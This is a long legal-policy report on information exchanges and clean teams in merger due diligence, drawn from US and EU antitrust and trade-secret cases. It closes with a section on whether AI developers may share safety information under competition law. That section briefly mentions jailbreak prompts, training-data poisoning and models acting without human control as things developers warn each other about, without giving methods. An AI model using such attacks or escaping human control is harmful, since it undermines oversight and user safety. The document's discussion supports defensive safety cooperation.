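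After a meeting on 9 June, a UnitedHealth official noted that he had too little information to draw conclusions about the plan. UnitedHealth then sent written questions, and PacifiCare's answers included the average discount it expected from pharmacies on brand-name drugs. On 28 June, PacifiCare also gave average plan prices from a sample of regions.

The discount was probably the most revealing figure. PacifiCare called it an average, but averaging hides individual prices only if they differ, and PacifiCare wanted pharmacies to sign a standard contract at a standard rate. Omnicare later signed at exactly the disclosed rate. Pallmeyer still thought the figure had some importance for valuing PacifiCare, and that UnitedHealth had been suitably careful in asking for averages and ranges. UnitedHealth's negotiators also seem not to have used the figure, since they settled for 12% in their own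 contract about a month after PacifiCare disclosed that it expected 16%. Omnicare would answer that UnitedHealth could accept a bad contract if it already planned to leave it.

On 2 July, four days before signing, Peter Frank, an actuary, met PacifiCare officials on UnitedHealth's behalf. Pallmeyer describes him as an outside actuary who apparently never formally joined the due diligence team, while Tinder says he worked for a UnitedHealth affiliate. PacifiCare told him the national average of its bids to the government. The officials he met were still involved in PacifiCare's dealings with the government over its bid, so he gave them UnitedHealth's average in a sealed envelope, meant for colleagues of theirs who had withdrawn from that work. Frank himself withdrew from UnitedHealth's dealings with the government over its own bid.

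Frank then wrote a summary for UnitedHealth that included PacifiCare's expected profit margin. He wrote it quickly so that lawyers could remove anything sensitive, but the court record doesn't show whether they read it or who opened the envelope. Because of these ordinary gaps in paperwork, the insurers couldn't prove that two of their better precautions had worked.

Jerry Knutson, a member of UnitedHealth's due diligence team, gave more serious evidence. He testified that the team had consulted outside colleagues about what it was learning because it needed their help to judge which information mattered. Pallmeyer found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that those colleagues included people who made decisions about UnitedHealth's drug plans. She also wrote that UnitedHealth had not "scrupulously" kept its team separate.

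Only one piece of evidence suggested that Omnicare was mentioned by name in the talks before signing. PacifiCare's chief executive recalled a colleague telling him that UnitedHealth was also having difficulties with Omnicare. Even if the colleague had heard this from UnitedHealth, Judge Pallmeyer saw nothing in the remark about prices or negotiating strategy.

### After the merger agreement

Pallmeyer next looked at the months between the signing and closing of the merger, when both insurers signed their contracts with Omnicare. She thought exchanges were harder to justify once the deal price was settled, but found almost no sign that the insurers had discussed prices or strategy for their drug plans in this period.

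The main exception was a memo that executives of both companies began circulating in September 2005. It set out options for managing pharmacy contracts after the merger, and suggested using PacifiCare's contracting subsidiary as a "stalking horse" to get the best terms. Omnicare read this as describing the plot. Pallmeyer thought it was a plan for the merged company, partly because the phrase appeared under only one of three options and executives were still circulating the memo in January 2006, after closing. Tinder adds that a PacifiCare executive sent the first draft with an e-mail proposing to discuss some "sensitive items voice to voice". No record shows what those items were.

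Other e-mails helped the insurers. In January 2006, UnitedHealth's manager for pharmacy contracts asked his counterpart at PacifiCare's subsidiary whether it had an agreement with Omnicare, which suggests he had not helped plan the switch. He also testified that he had been told to have no contact with PacifiCare before closing. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Appeals Court Clarifies the Bounds of Lawful Information Exchanges*, he had not received the price information.

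### Why the insurers still won

Omnicare had no direct evidence of an agreement, such as an admission. A plaintiff can rely on circumstantial evidence, but some of it must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. If the evidence fits independent action just as well as a conspiracy, the judge can end the case without a trial. Judge Pallmeyer did so in January 2009, and the appeals court agreed two years later.

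PacifiCare had its own believable reason for bargaining hard. It thought Omnicare's terms were too expensive and in places unlawful, and it won federal approval without Omnicare in its network. Another national insurer, Humana, did the same. By late 2005 Omnicare was accepting other companies' standard contracts, and it signed PacifiCare's without a counteroffer. Omnicare knew about the planned merger by then but did not ask for a clause to stop UnitedHealth from using the contract.

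Omnicare also pointed to the merger agreement, which required UnitedHealth's approval before PacifiCare took on unusual liabilities above $3 million. Buyers often ask for such a clause so that the business doesn't take on large debts before they own it. A separate letter exempted the drug-plan contracts, so PacifiCare could sign with Omnicare without that approval. The insurers produced this letter only after two years of litigation, a delay that Pallmeyer called regrettable and puzzling.

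The appeals court relied heavily on how the insurers had handled the data. It found that they had exchanged only "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel", as Wolters Kluwer quotes it. According to Paul, Weiss's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of “Buyers’ Cartel” Claim* (2011), the court also accepted that UnitedHealth needed the figures to value PacifiCare. The court added that an exchange of prices can support an inference of price-fixing but does not prove it.

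The courts decided only that Omnicare could not prove a conspiracy, although the decision is sometimes treated as approval of the insurers' clean team. Pallmeyer did not go on to consider whether the insurers' conduct had restrained trade. She also left the evidence of a leak unresolved, because even a proven leak would not have been enough on its own, but she warned that it might have been enough together with other evidence of impropriety. The decision therefore gives little reassurance to a company that copies the insurers' rules but exchanges customers' actual prices.

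The insurers' precautions didn't prevent a long lawsuit. Judge Pallmeyer refused to dismiss the case in 2007, and the parties later filed tens of thousands of pages of exhibits. The FTC might also have had an easier case than Omnicare did, because it can challenge an information exchange under section 5 of the FTC Act without proving a conspiracy to fix prices.

### Chief executives with no reason to talk

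The FTC used that power against Bosley, the largest American manager of hair transplant practices. In July 2012 Bosley's owner agreed to buy a competitor, Hair Club, for $163.5 million. When it announced the settlement, the FTC (2013) alleged that the two chief executives had been telling each other about prices and plans for at least four years. Much of this must have happened before there was a deal, so the companies could not easily call it due diligence.

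Bosley considered these conversations normal business and said it had held similar ones with other competitors, according to the FTC's *Analysis to Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2013). The FTC argued that a company that knows a rival's plans may decide not to open an office in a particular city or offer a bigger discount, even if neither side has promised anything. It did not allege that the two companies had agreed on prices.

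Bosley admitted no violation and paid no fine. The FTC's order bars it for 20 years from giving competitors sensitive information or asking them for it. Bosley must also train its executives and sales staff every year, and let the FTC inspect its records on five days' notice. The order makes an exception for information reasonably necessary for "legally supervised due diligence", so Bosley can still investigate a real purchase with lawyers in charge.

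### Customer prices in a real purchase

In July 1996 Insilco, an American maker of aluminium tubes for vehicle radiators and coolers, bought its American competitor Helima from Helima's German parent, Lingemann. Before closing, Insilco asked for and received price quotes for individual customers, accounts of past negotiations and future pricing strategies for each customer, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Insilco Corporation* (1998). The complaint doesn't explain how the FTC found out, though the companies' files would have been an obvious source once the agency was investigating the purchase.

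Insilco and Helima were almost the only suppliers of these tubes in North America, and customers could use either company's product. If one company knew the other's price for a customer, it knew most of the competition for that order. The FTC treated requesting and receiving the data as a violation even though the deal went through, so companies can't assume that closing a deal will cure an unlawful exchange.

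Insilco had to sell two of the mills it had acquired, to restore the competition lost through the purchase. For the exchange itself, the FTC imposed only a restriction on future deals. According to the FTC's *Insilco Corporation; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1997), Insilco could no longer swap such data directly with a merger partner. If either side needed the data to assess a purchase, an independent agent would first have to mask the customers' identities, which is one of the main safeguards of a clean team.

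### Buyers that also took control

US authorities have collected money mainly where the buyer also started running the target's business. Computer Associates' agreement to buy the software company Platinum required Platinum to get the buyer's approval for any discount above 20% off the list price, and a Computer Associates vice-president at Platinum applied this rule. The companies settled in 2002 for $638,000. Pallmeyer contrasted this clause with the one in the UnitedHealth agreement, because a limit on ordinary discounts does little to protect the value of the purchase and stops the target from competing.

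The next year, Gemstar paid about $5.7 million. In July 2000 it had merged with TV Guide, which sold a competing on-screen programme guide to cable companies. According to the Department of Justice, the two companies had stopped competing before the merger. They divided up customers, agreed on the prices and terms to offer, and delayed some negotiations until after closing, a tactic they called "slow rolling". This required them to share information about their customers and offers. The government drew much of its evidence from the companies' own documents. A clean team would not have made this arrangement lawful, because the companies' goal was to coordinate.

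XCL and Verdun, the oil companies that paid the record US penalty in 2025, also had both access to EP Energy's data and some control over its business. The FTC alleged that EP gave them customer contracts, prices and production reports with few limits on who could use them. XCL and Verdun could also approve or reject ordinary spending above $250,000. The limit in the UnitedHealth deal was $3 million and applied to unusual liabilities. When EP ran short of oil because drilling had stopped, XCL helped decide how to deal with EP's customers. In Texas, Verdun told EP to raise its prices in the next round of contracts.

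This went on for 94 days in 2021, until the companies amended their agreement to give EP back control. The FTC was reviewing the merger at the time, which is probably how it learned of the conduct. The three companies paid about 0.4% of the $1.4 billion purchase price. Before adjusting for inflation, that sum was only slightly more than Gemstar had paid 22 years earlier.

### Altice and PT Portugal

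The European Commission has imposed much larger fines. In December 2014 the telecoms group Altice agreed to buy PT Portugal, the country's main telephone company, for €7.4 billion. Altice already owned two smaller competitors there. The Commission approved the purchase in April 2015, on condition that Altice sell both, and the deal closed in June.

The purchase agreement gave Altice a veto over many of PT Portugal's ordinary decisions, including some about prices, senior staff and fairly small contracts. Altice also intervened in practice, for example by giving instructions on a marketing campaign. During the same months, PT Portugal's managers gave Altice detailed information about current business and future plans. No clean team or confidentiality agreement limited who at Altice could receive it, even though Altice still owned PT Portugal's competitors. The Commission began asking questions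 after the press reported that the companies had been in contact before the deal was approved.

In April 2018 the European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million, half for putting the deal into effect before notifying it and half for doing so before approval.

| | Fine for acting before notification | Fine for acting before approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2018 | €62.25 million | €62.25 million | €124.5 million |
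| General Court, 2021 | €56.025 million | €62.25 million | €118.275 million |
| Court of Justice, 2023 | €52.9125 million | €62.25 million | €115.1625 million |

The General Court cut the first fine by 10% because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing it. In November 2023, the Court of Justice (Case C-746/21 P) reduced the same fine to €52,912,500 because the Commission had not properly explained why it set both fines at the same level. Summaries differ about the size of this second cut because some compare the new fine with the General Court's amount (about €3.1 million lower) and others with the Commission's original fine (15% lower).

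Neither court decided whether an exchange of information can be gun-jumping by itself. The Commission had relied on the vetoes, the interventions and the exchange together. A future buyer could therefore argue that it only received information and did not control the target. That argument might defeat a gun-jumping charge, but the buyer could still face a case under Article 101.

### What separates the accepted exchange from the punished ones

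| Case | Purpose | Detail | Who received the data | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Valuation | Averages and ranges | Mostly a restricted team, with some leaks | Outside lawyers |
| Bosley | None that the FTC accepted | Price floors, discounts and plans | The rival's chief executive | None reported |
| Insilco | A real purchase | Prices and plans for each customer | The buyer, with no limits reported | None reported |
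| Computer Associates | Control of discounts | Names and proposed discounts | An executive approving discounts | None effective |
| Gemstar | Coordination before closing | Customers and terms | People running the businesses | None effective |
| XCL and Verdun | A purchase, but also early control | Contracts, prices and production | People running the buyers' businesses | None effective |
| Altice | A purchase, but also early control | Current business and future plans | The buyer's managers | No clean team |

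Making a genuine purchase did not protect Insilco, because the company asked for prices by customer in a market with hardly any other suppliers. UnitedHealth's purchase was also genuine, but the company kept its team separate less carefully than it had promised. It probably benefited most from outside lawyers keeping individual contract prices out of the exchange, which left the colleagues whom the team consulted with less to misuse. If so, a clean team should put much of its effort into deciding which data to request. Rules about who is on the team are easier to break by accident than a rule that keeps a document out of the exchange.

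This comparison has limits. Omnicare was a private plaintiff that had to prove an agreement, while the American agencies brought the other US cases under various laws and settled them all. Most of the companies in those cases never contested the allegations at trial. Pallmeyer quotes William Blumenthal, a former FTC general counsel, who called the agencies' cases on early coordination "easy cases that involved egregious conduct". Those cases give little guidance on harder ones, such as a case in which a buyer's clean team reads individual prices under strict rules and then leaks one.

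Fines are also a poor measure of how dangerous an exchange is. Bosley and Insilco paid none for their exchanges, although Bosley's had gone on for years. The large fines were for taking control too early, and the authorities didn't set a separate amount for the data. A company that shares data without taking control could still face an investigation, a delayed merger or a 20-year order, even if it isn't fined.

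### Breaches that nobody finds

These cases don't show how often clean teams leak, because the authorities don't publish the number of clean teams or the number of breaches that companies deal with privately. The seven published cases are consistent with either a handful of breaches over three decades or hundreds.

Some kinds of breach are also more likely to be discovered than others. The FTC found Bosley's exchanges because it was already reviewing a merger. Press reports alerted the European Commission to Altice, and Omnicare sued because it had lost money on a contract and could see who had gained. Investigators may never look at the companies' files if a deal is too small to need a merger filing. If a merger closes, the injured company becomes part of the one that misused its data and has nobody left to sue. A customer that pays slightly too much after a leak will usually not know why.

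Investigators are also more likely to find a written breach than a spoken one. The people at UnitedHealth who consulted their colleagues, and the PacifiCare executive who wanted to talk "voice to voice", became known only because Omnicare, a determined plaintiff, questioned witnesses and collected e-mails. Even then, Omnicare could not establish who had read what was in one envelope. Most clean teams never face that kind of examination, so the lack of a reported breach is weak evidence that their members kept quiet.

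## When data are used after a failed deal or leak through an adviser

Antitrust penalties don't compensate a company whose secrets a competitor has used. For that, the company has to sue, usually for trade secret misappropriation or breach of the confidentiality agreement. In the three American cases below, companies sued and have recovered large sums or may yet do so. None of the cases involved a working clean team, so they are better evidence of the danger than of how well clean teams reduce it.

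### Propel Fuels v. Phillips 66

Propel Fuels, a small Californian company, sold renewable diesel and an ethanol-based fuel called E85. In September 2017 it signed a confidentiality agreement with the oil company Phillips 66, which was considering buying it, and promised not to negotiate with other buyers. Propel then shared its business model, sales data and fuel technology, according to Mondaq.

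According to the trial judge's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (Markman, 2025), Phillips staff then opened Propel's data store more than 6,300 times and downloaded 2,768 records. In March 2018 Phillips offered $40 million for Propel, plus up to $25 million for its managers if the business met certain targets. In May a strategy adviser at Phillips wrote that Phillips was buying "a ten-year head start in renewables".

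On 7 June Nick Dombalis, the executive supervising the purchase, advised his boss against it. He wrote that Phillips knew much more than it had four months earlier and didn't need Propel's brand, and that time was working against Propel, which was short of cash. Twenty days later he assured Propel's second-in-command that the deal needed only the chairman's approval. Phillips ended the talks on Friday 24 August. The following Monday, Dombalis's team notified Californian regulators that Phillips planned to enter the market, and by February 2019 Phillips was switching its diesel sales to renewable diesel.

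The people who had investigated Propel also built the competing business. They first tried to remove Propel's information from the files. One employee deleted the word "Propel" from a list that scored possible station sites, and another stripped Propel's data out of the financial models. In September, he e-mailed Dombalis a spreadsheet under the subject line "Here. Take it. It's yours." The spreadsheet still contained some of Propel's numbers.

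In October 2024 a jury found that Phillips had misappropriated trade secrets wilfully and maliciously, and awarded Propel $604.9 million. The jury estimated that Phillips had gained this amount, which was far more than Propel had hoped to sell for. The jury had to decide separately on each of 88 claimed secrets, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025).

California law also let the judge punish the defendant by adding exemplary damages of up to twice the jury's award. Propel asked for the maximum of $1.2 billion. Markman instead awarded $195 million, which was three times the sum of the $40 million price and the $25 million for managers. The confidentiality agreement had excluded punitive damages, but in California a company can't use a contract to limit what it owes for wilful injury.

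Markman noted that Phillips executives knew about clean teams but didn't think the deal was significant enough to justify the effort and expense. By "clean team" he mostly meant a new group that had never seen Propel's data and could build the new business after the talks failed. Phillips had neither this kind of team nor the usual kind. Its case therefore shows what can happen without a clean team, but not how often clean team members break their promises.

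Phillips argued that a new team would have been expensive and that clean teams were unusual in the oil industry. Markman found the evidence that they were unusual unpersuasive. He thought Phillips should have returned, destroyed or locked away everything it had received, without trying to determine which items were legally secret. He added that if this was too hard or too expensive, Phillips "probably should have just acquired Propel".

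With interest, the judgment came to $833 million. Markman refused a new trial in October 2025, and Phillips appealed the following month. The appeal was pending in February 2026, according to Phillips 66's *Contingencies and Commitments* (2026), a section of its annual report. The company denies any wrongdoing and believes that neither the law nor the facts support the verdict. If it loses, each year of delay will add about $83 million in interest, at a rate of 10%.

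### Hallmark v. Monitor Clipper Partners

Secrets can also leak through a company's own adviser. In December 2001 the greeting card maker Hallmark hired the consulting firm Monitor to study how people buy cards. Monitor gave the work to a dedicated team and signed several confidentiality agreements. But two of Monitor's original partners had also founded a private equity firm, Monitor Clipper Partners (Clipper), headquartered in Monitor's building. The appeal judge, Wollman (2014), wrote in *Hallmark Cards, Incorporated v. Monitor Clipper Partners, LLC* that some Monitor consultants worked only for Clipper, which attracted investors by advertising its "privileged access" to Monitor's resources.

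Clipper became interested in Recycled Paper Greetings, a competitor of Hallmark that was up for auction. It asked consultants on the Hallmark team for their research and received five presentations. Clipper used these to set its bid and raise the money for it, telling potential investors about Monitor's work with Hallmark. It won the auction.

Hallmark became suspicious when Clipper announced the purchase, and asked Clipper and Monitor to preserve their records. Instead they erased hard drives and kept denying that Clipper had ever had the research. Hallmark took Monitor to arbitration in 2006 with little evidence. The arbitrator concluded that Monitor had been careless but had not deliberately passed the presentations to anyone outside the firm. He awarded Hallmark $4.1 million, most of which was the fee it had paid for one project.

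The arbitrator also ordered an independent search of Monitor's computer logs. In 2008 the search found two e-mails with the five presentations attached, and Monitor paid another $12.5 million to settle the reopened dispute. Hallmark then sued Clipper, and a jury awarded $21.3 million in compensatory and $10 million in punitive damages, which the appeal court upheld in July 2014. Hallmark's awards and settlement came to $47.9 million, almost twelve times the arbitrator's original award of $4.1 million. Without the two e-mails, Hallmark would probably have received little more than that original award.

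Clipper argued that the research was four years old and that Hallmark had already published its main conclusions. The court replied that Hallmark had published only generalities, and that other information about the market was so scarce that old research was still valuable. A rule that treats data as harmless after three months may work for some prices, but three months would be much too short for this kind of study.

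Monitor's promises to Hallmark conflicted with its ties to Clipper, whose strategy depended on Monitor's clients. A merger target is in a worse position than Hallmark was, because the buyer chooses and pays the consultants who read the target's files. The target should therefore ask each consulting firm about its investment affiliates and its other clients in the industry, and whether any team member could profit from either. An agreement like Intertek's, which requires only the name of an outside firm, would not reveal these connections.

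It also matters that an adviser keeps each client's information within the team serving that client. The arbitrator found that Monitor had circulated Hallmark's information widely among employees outside the Hallmark team. The risk of such internal sharing is another reason for a target to keep its files in its own data room.

### TAOS v. Intersil

Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions (TAOS) and Intersil both made sensors that adjust a screen's brightness to the light around it. Silicon sensors also detect infrared light, which people can't see, so switching on an old-fashioned light bulb could make a screen far too bright. Filters solved this but added to the cost. TAOS instead put two kinds of detector on the chip. Covered detectors picked up only infrared, while exposed ones picked up both infrared and visible light, so a processor could compare their readings to work out how much of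 the light was visible. While developing a new sensor, TAOS found that alternating the two kinds one for one made the sensor more sensitive.

TAOS explained this unreleased design to Intersil in June 2004, during confidential merger talks. The talks failed in August. On the last day of that month, Intersil decided to use the same alternating pattern in a sensor it was already developing. One of its design engineers later admitted learning of the pattern during the talks. Experts for both companies testified that there was no evidence of Intersil developing it independently, according to the appeal judge, Taranto (2018), in *Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions, Inc. v. Renesas Electronics America, Inc*. (Renesas later bought Intersil.)

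TAOS sued in 2008. In 2015 a jury found that Intersil had misused three secrets and awarded TAOS $48.8 million of Intersil's profits. The appeal court upheld the finding on the alternating pattern but rejected the other two. TAOS had claimed that Intersil chose cheap plastic packaging after seeing what glass cost TAOS, but an Intersil document from February 2004, before the talks, already favoured plastic.

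The other rejected claim concerned TAOS's financial data, which Intersil had used to decide whether to buy TAOS or expand its own sensor business. The contract allowed each side to use the data to evaluate the other in connection with the talks, and the court held that this covered a "build vs. buy" comparison. A buyer may therefore be free to use a target's data to decide against buying it. Markman took a harsher view of Phillips, which had based its business case for entering the market alone on its knowledge of Propel's secrets. The rulings don't directly conflict, since they applied different states' laws and Phillips also reused Propel's data. A seller could write a narrower purpose clause, but the buyer's board would still know why it had turned down the purchase.

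### How the courts priced a head start

The appeal court also threw out the $48.8 million. More than 90% of it came from sales between 2008 and 2014, long after TAOS had put its sensor on the market. By then, anyone could lawfully buy the sensor, take it apart and copy the pattern, unless a patent prevented it. Intersil's unfair gain was therefore limited to its head start, and the trial court had to work out how long that lasted.

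Working out when the head start ended required two estimates, which the appeal court reviewed in April 2025 (summarised in Crouch (2025), *Federal Circuit on Trade Secret Remedies in AMS-OSRAM v. Renesas*). The first was when Intersil could have learned the pattern lawfully. This was 28 February 2005, when TAOS released its sensor, because taking the sensor apart would have taken only about a week. Intersil actually did so in January 2006. The second was how long Intersil would then have needed to recreate the pattern in its own products, which was 26 months. Counting 26 months from the release date, the head start ended around the end of April 2007.

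| Date | Event | Did Intersil lose the profits? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | TAOS releases its sensor | |
| September 2006 | Apple chooses Intersil's sensor for an iPod | Yes |
| April 2007 | The head start ends | |
| June 2007 | Intersil begins selling to Apple | Yes, because it had won the contract in time |
| By March 2008 | Apple chooses Intersil's sensor for the iPhone 3G | No |

The iPod profits came to about $8.5 million. In a second trial in 2021, a jury also awarded $64 million in exemplary damages, according to the National Law Review, but Texas law capped these at twice the profits, or $17.1 million. Intersil owed another $6.6 million or so for breaching the contract on other products, according to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Affirms Trade Secret/ Contract Damages Award* (2025).

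The result depended heavily on the 26-month head start. Intersil had argued for a seven-month head start, which would have ended in September 2005, a year before Apple chose its sensor. That would probably have eliminated both the $8.5 million and the exemplary damages. The court preferred the longer period because Intersil had little experience with these sensors and lagged far behind its competitors, though nobody could observe how long Intersil would have taken on its own. By this reasoning, a company with weak engineers owes more for copying than one with strong engineers, which makes sense because copying saves it more time.

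The companies eventually agreed on a judgment of $51.8 million, which TAOS's new owner, ams OSRAM (2025), announced on 27 May 2025. TAOS's lawyers at Munck Wilson Mandala say Intersil had certified that it destroyed the confidential materials. The 2015 jury found that Intersil had breached the contract by keeping documents, and awarded TAOS $1 for that breach.

### What damages achieve

Damages take years to obtain. Propel waited six years after the talks for a verdict, and the judge then suspended collection of the money. Hallmark's case ended nine years after Clipper obtained the research, and TAOS's almost 21 years after its merger talks. Interest compensates for part of the delay, and made up about a third of the $48.2 million the trial court awarded TAOS. But it doesn't help a company that runs out of money in the meantime. Propel nearly defaulted on its loans after Phillips left, and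 other possible partners wondered why the deal had failed. TAOS could afford to continue partly because its lawyers agreed to be paid only if they won.

A company must also prove that its competitor used the data, and what that use was worth. In the Hallmark case, the jury calculated both the research costs Clipper had saved and the fee it would have paid for a licence. Wollman observed that both figures would have been zero if Clipper had only read the presentations "for its own edification". A buyer that reads a rival's costs and then bids slightly more confidently leaves much less evidence than one that copies a spreadsheet.

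Courts have not even settled how to measure the gain from using another company's secrets. Tata Consultancy Services used Computer Sciences Corporation's secrets, and in 2025 a federal appeals court allowed Computer Sciences to recover the development costs Tata had saved. That conflicts with another appeals court's earlier ruling, according to Greenberg Traurig. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's challenge to the $168 million judgment, as Law360's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge To $168M Trade Secret Award* reports, so the measure may still depend on where the company sues.

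Damages also cannot make the information secret again. Phillips will still know how to run a renewable diesel business, whatever happens on appeal. A court can sometimes order a company to stop using a secret, but the trial judge in the TAOS case refused to do so in 2016 because any head start was in the past and did not bear on future harm.

The best argument for large awards is that they discourage other companies from misusing data. Markman expected his judgment to make public companies conduct due diligence fairly. The verdict and exemplary damages together came to $800 million, about twelve times what Phillips had offered for Propel and for its managers meeting their targets. Executives who know about an award that large may well be more willing to pay for a clean team.

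Whether the award is large enough to deter misuse depends on how often companies get caught. If a court only takes back the gain, a company that loses half the time still keeps half its gains on average. A company would expect to profit from misuse unless it put its chance of losing above the gain divided by the total award. For Phillips, that threshold is $604.9 million divided by $799.9 million, or 76%, before counting legal fees and damage to its reputation. Adding the $1.2 billion that Propel requested to the $604.9 million would have lowered the threshold to a third, the same as for Intersil's iPod sales. Hallmark came close to finding nothing, so 76% looks like a high threshold.

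Courts also often overturn large awards. A jury awarded the tyre inventor Coda $64 million against Goodyear in 2022, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Federal Circuit agreed, according to Snell & Wilmer (2025). In July 2026 another appeals court cancelled a $40 million award to Comet Technologies and ordered a new trial. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026) explains that Comet must now prove its competitor could not readily have found the information by proper means. The insulin pump maker Insulet also lost its victory on appeal, according to Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026).

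### Independent work that looks like copying

Defendants reply that some of these awards punish companies for developing their own ideas. A buyer usually investigates a target because it already wants to enter the target's market. Phillips's plans in 2017 relied increasingly on renewable diesel, and California has incentives for producing and selling low-carbon fuel, as Claims Journal's *Phillips 66 Hit With $604.9M US Verdict in Fuel Trade-Secrets Case* (2024) notes. An oil company had good reason to sell such fuel there even if it knew nothing about Propel. When talks fail, entering the market alone is often the obvious next step, and engineers working on the same problem may find the same solution.

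The objection is reasonable, though it didn't help Phillips much, because Propel could point to its own data in Phillips's files. It is stronger where the claimed secret is vague. In the Goodyear case, the trial judge found that Coda had not defined its claimed secrets precisely enough, that they weren't secret, and that Coda had not conveyed them to Goodyear. If juries too often mistake similarity for copying, very large awards could discourage honest buyers from investigating small companies.

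A clean team helps an honest buyer by creating evidence of who did not see the data. Intersil defeated the claim about plastic packaging with a document that predated the talks. It had no similar evidence for the alternating pattern, and one of its designers had learned of the pattern from TAOS. If an outside engineer on a clean team had assessed TAOS's technology instead, and Intersil's designers had then found the pattern themselves, the team's membership list and access records would have supported their account.

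A buyer that might build a competing product should therefore save a dated copy of its own plans before the talks begin. If the deal fails, people from outside both the clean team and the wider deal team can take over the project, working from that copy and public sources. They shouldn't inherit the deal team's spreadsheets, even with the target's name removed. Their instructions also need checking, because if Dombalis had told a new team which 30 petrol stations to convert first, its members could have used Propel's site scores without seeing them.

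The executive in charge is harder to replace. The person who decides whether to enter the market is often the one who has just rejected the purchase after months of reports about the target. Another executive can make that decision, as long as the first one stays out of the discussion. Dombalis had already stepped aside from parts of other deals.

All this costs money, and a buyer may reasonably hesitate to spend it on a small purchase. A cheaper option is to keep the few people who would design or run a competing product out of the data room from the start. They are fairly easy to identify when a company is already comparing the cost of buying with the cost of building, as Intersil was in the summer of 2004.

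## Whether competition law lets AI developers exchange safety information

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have reasons to share secrets even when none wants to buy another. If one finds a prompt that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, the same prompt may work on its rivals' models, and a quick warning could prevent serious harm. But the companies compete for customers, so section 1 of the Sherman Act covers the warning as it would cover two box makers comparing what they pay for paper.

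Public debate in 2026 often conflated exchanging safety information, testing rivals' models, and agreeing to slow development. American law would probably permit most exchanges and tests if the companies kept commercially sensitive details away from people who could use them, which is the purpose of a clean team. An agreement to slow development is much riskier legally. A clean team can't reduce that risk, because the agreement would delay improvements for customers whoever saw the sensitive details.

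| | Main objection | Likely treatment in the US | What a clean team could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety information | A warning can reveal a rival's plans | Rule of reason, probably lawful if limited to safety | Remove the plans before the warning reaches product managers |
| Testing one another's models | Testers learn about an unreleased product | Rule of reason, probably lawful if the test needs what they see | Limit who tests and what they report |
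| Agreeing to slow development | Customers wait longer for better models | Possibly illegal whatever the motive | Nothing |

### How US law would probably treat each act

Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to exchanges of safety information and tests of rivals' models, instead of condemning them outright as they do price-fixing. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that most safety work would survive a legal challenge, but that companies may avoid it anyway because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing.

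A warning about a dangerous prompt should be easy to defend under competition law, since it helps other developers protect their users and contains no information about prices. It becomes harder to defend if it includes commercial information. If a developer tells its rivals that the model it will release in March can already break into bank networks, they learn roughly how strong the product is and when it is coming, and can speed up or slow down their own work in response. An outside security specialist could receive the full account and pass on only what the others need to fix their own models. But the exchange would go on for years, which makes it harder to justify than a buyer's one-off investigation.

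Testing a rival's model exposes more, because a tester who spends a week with an unreleased model learns its strengths as well as its dangers. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this. The companies may also have worried about copying, which would be a problem even without antitrust law. Using testers who have no say over prices, release dates or research plans would address much of the antitrust objection, especially if they reported only the safety results.

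Exchanges and tests might also qualify for protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research activities including prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and the Act can limit a successful plaintiff to its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

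That exclusion matters for what Felstead calls a coordinated pause. In such a pause, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop work on that type of model until they have reduced the danger. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

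Developers could reply that they are repairing a faulty product, which is different from steelmakers agreeing to make less steel. A 1978 Supreme Court decision makes this harder to argue. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering is unsafe. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. A short pause to fix a specific flaw would probably do better in court than an open-ended limit on how fast models improve, but even the short pause would be legally risky.

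Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down on its own. But it can easily go from acting alone to making an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project gets close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it.

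A coordinated pause combines all three acts: a test, a report to competitors and a joint stop. Companies could test and report without promising to stop, and each would then decide for itself from the results whether to delay. If they all delayed in the same week, a plaintiff might still allege an unspoken agreement, so each company should keep dated records of its own reasons.

### What developers already exchange

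Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks) or ways to corrupt its training data.
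- Threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control.

Information about capabilities is the most sensitive of these under competition law because it can reveal how advanced an unreleased model is, whereas knowing who recently attacked a company reveals little about its next product.

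Members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for prompts that could be used for either research or an attack. It plans to try sharing with developers outside the Forum. This would help address another possible objection, that a group of large companies keeps its warnings from smaller competitors and then sells safer products than they can.

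The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about the mechanism. For United Launch Alliance, by contrast, the FTC published a list of who could see a satellite maker's data and under what conditions. Without a similar list, outsiders can't judge whether the Forum's warnings go only to security staff or also to people who plan products.

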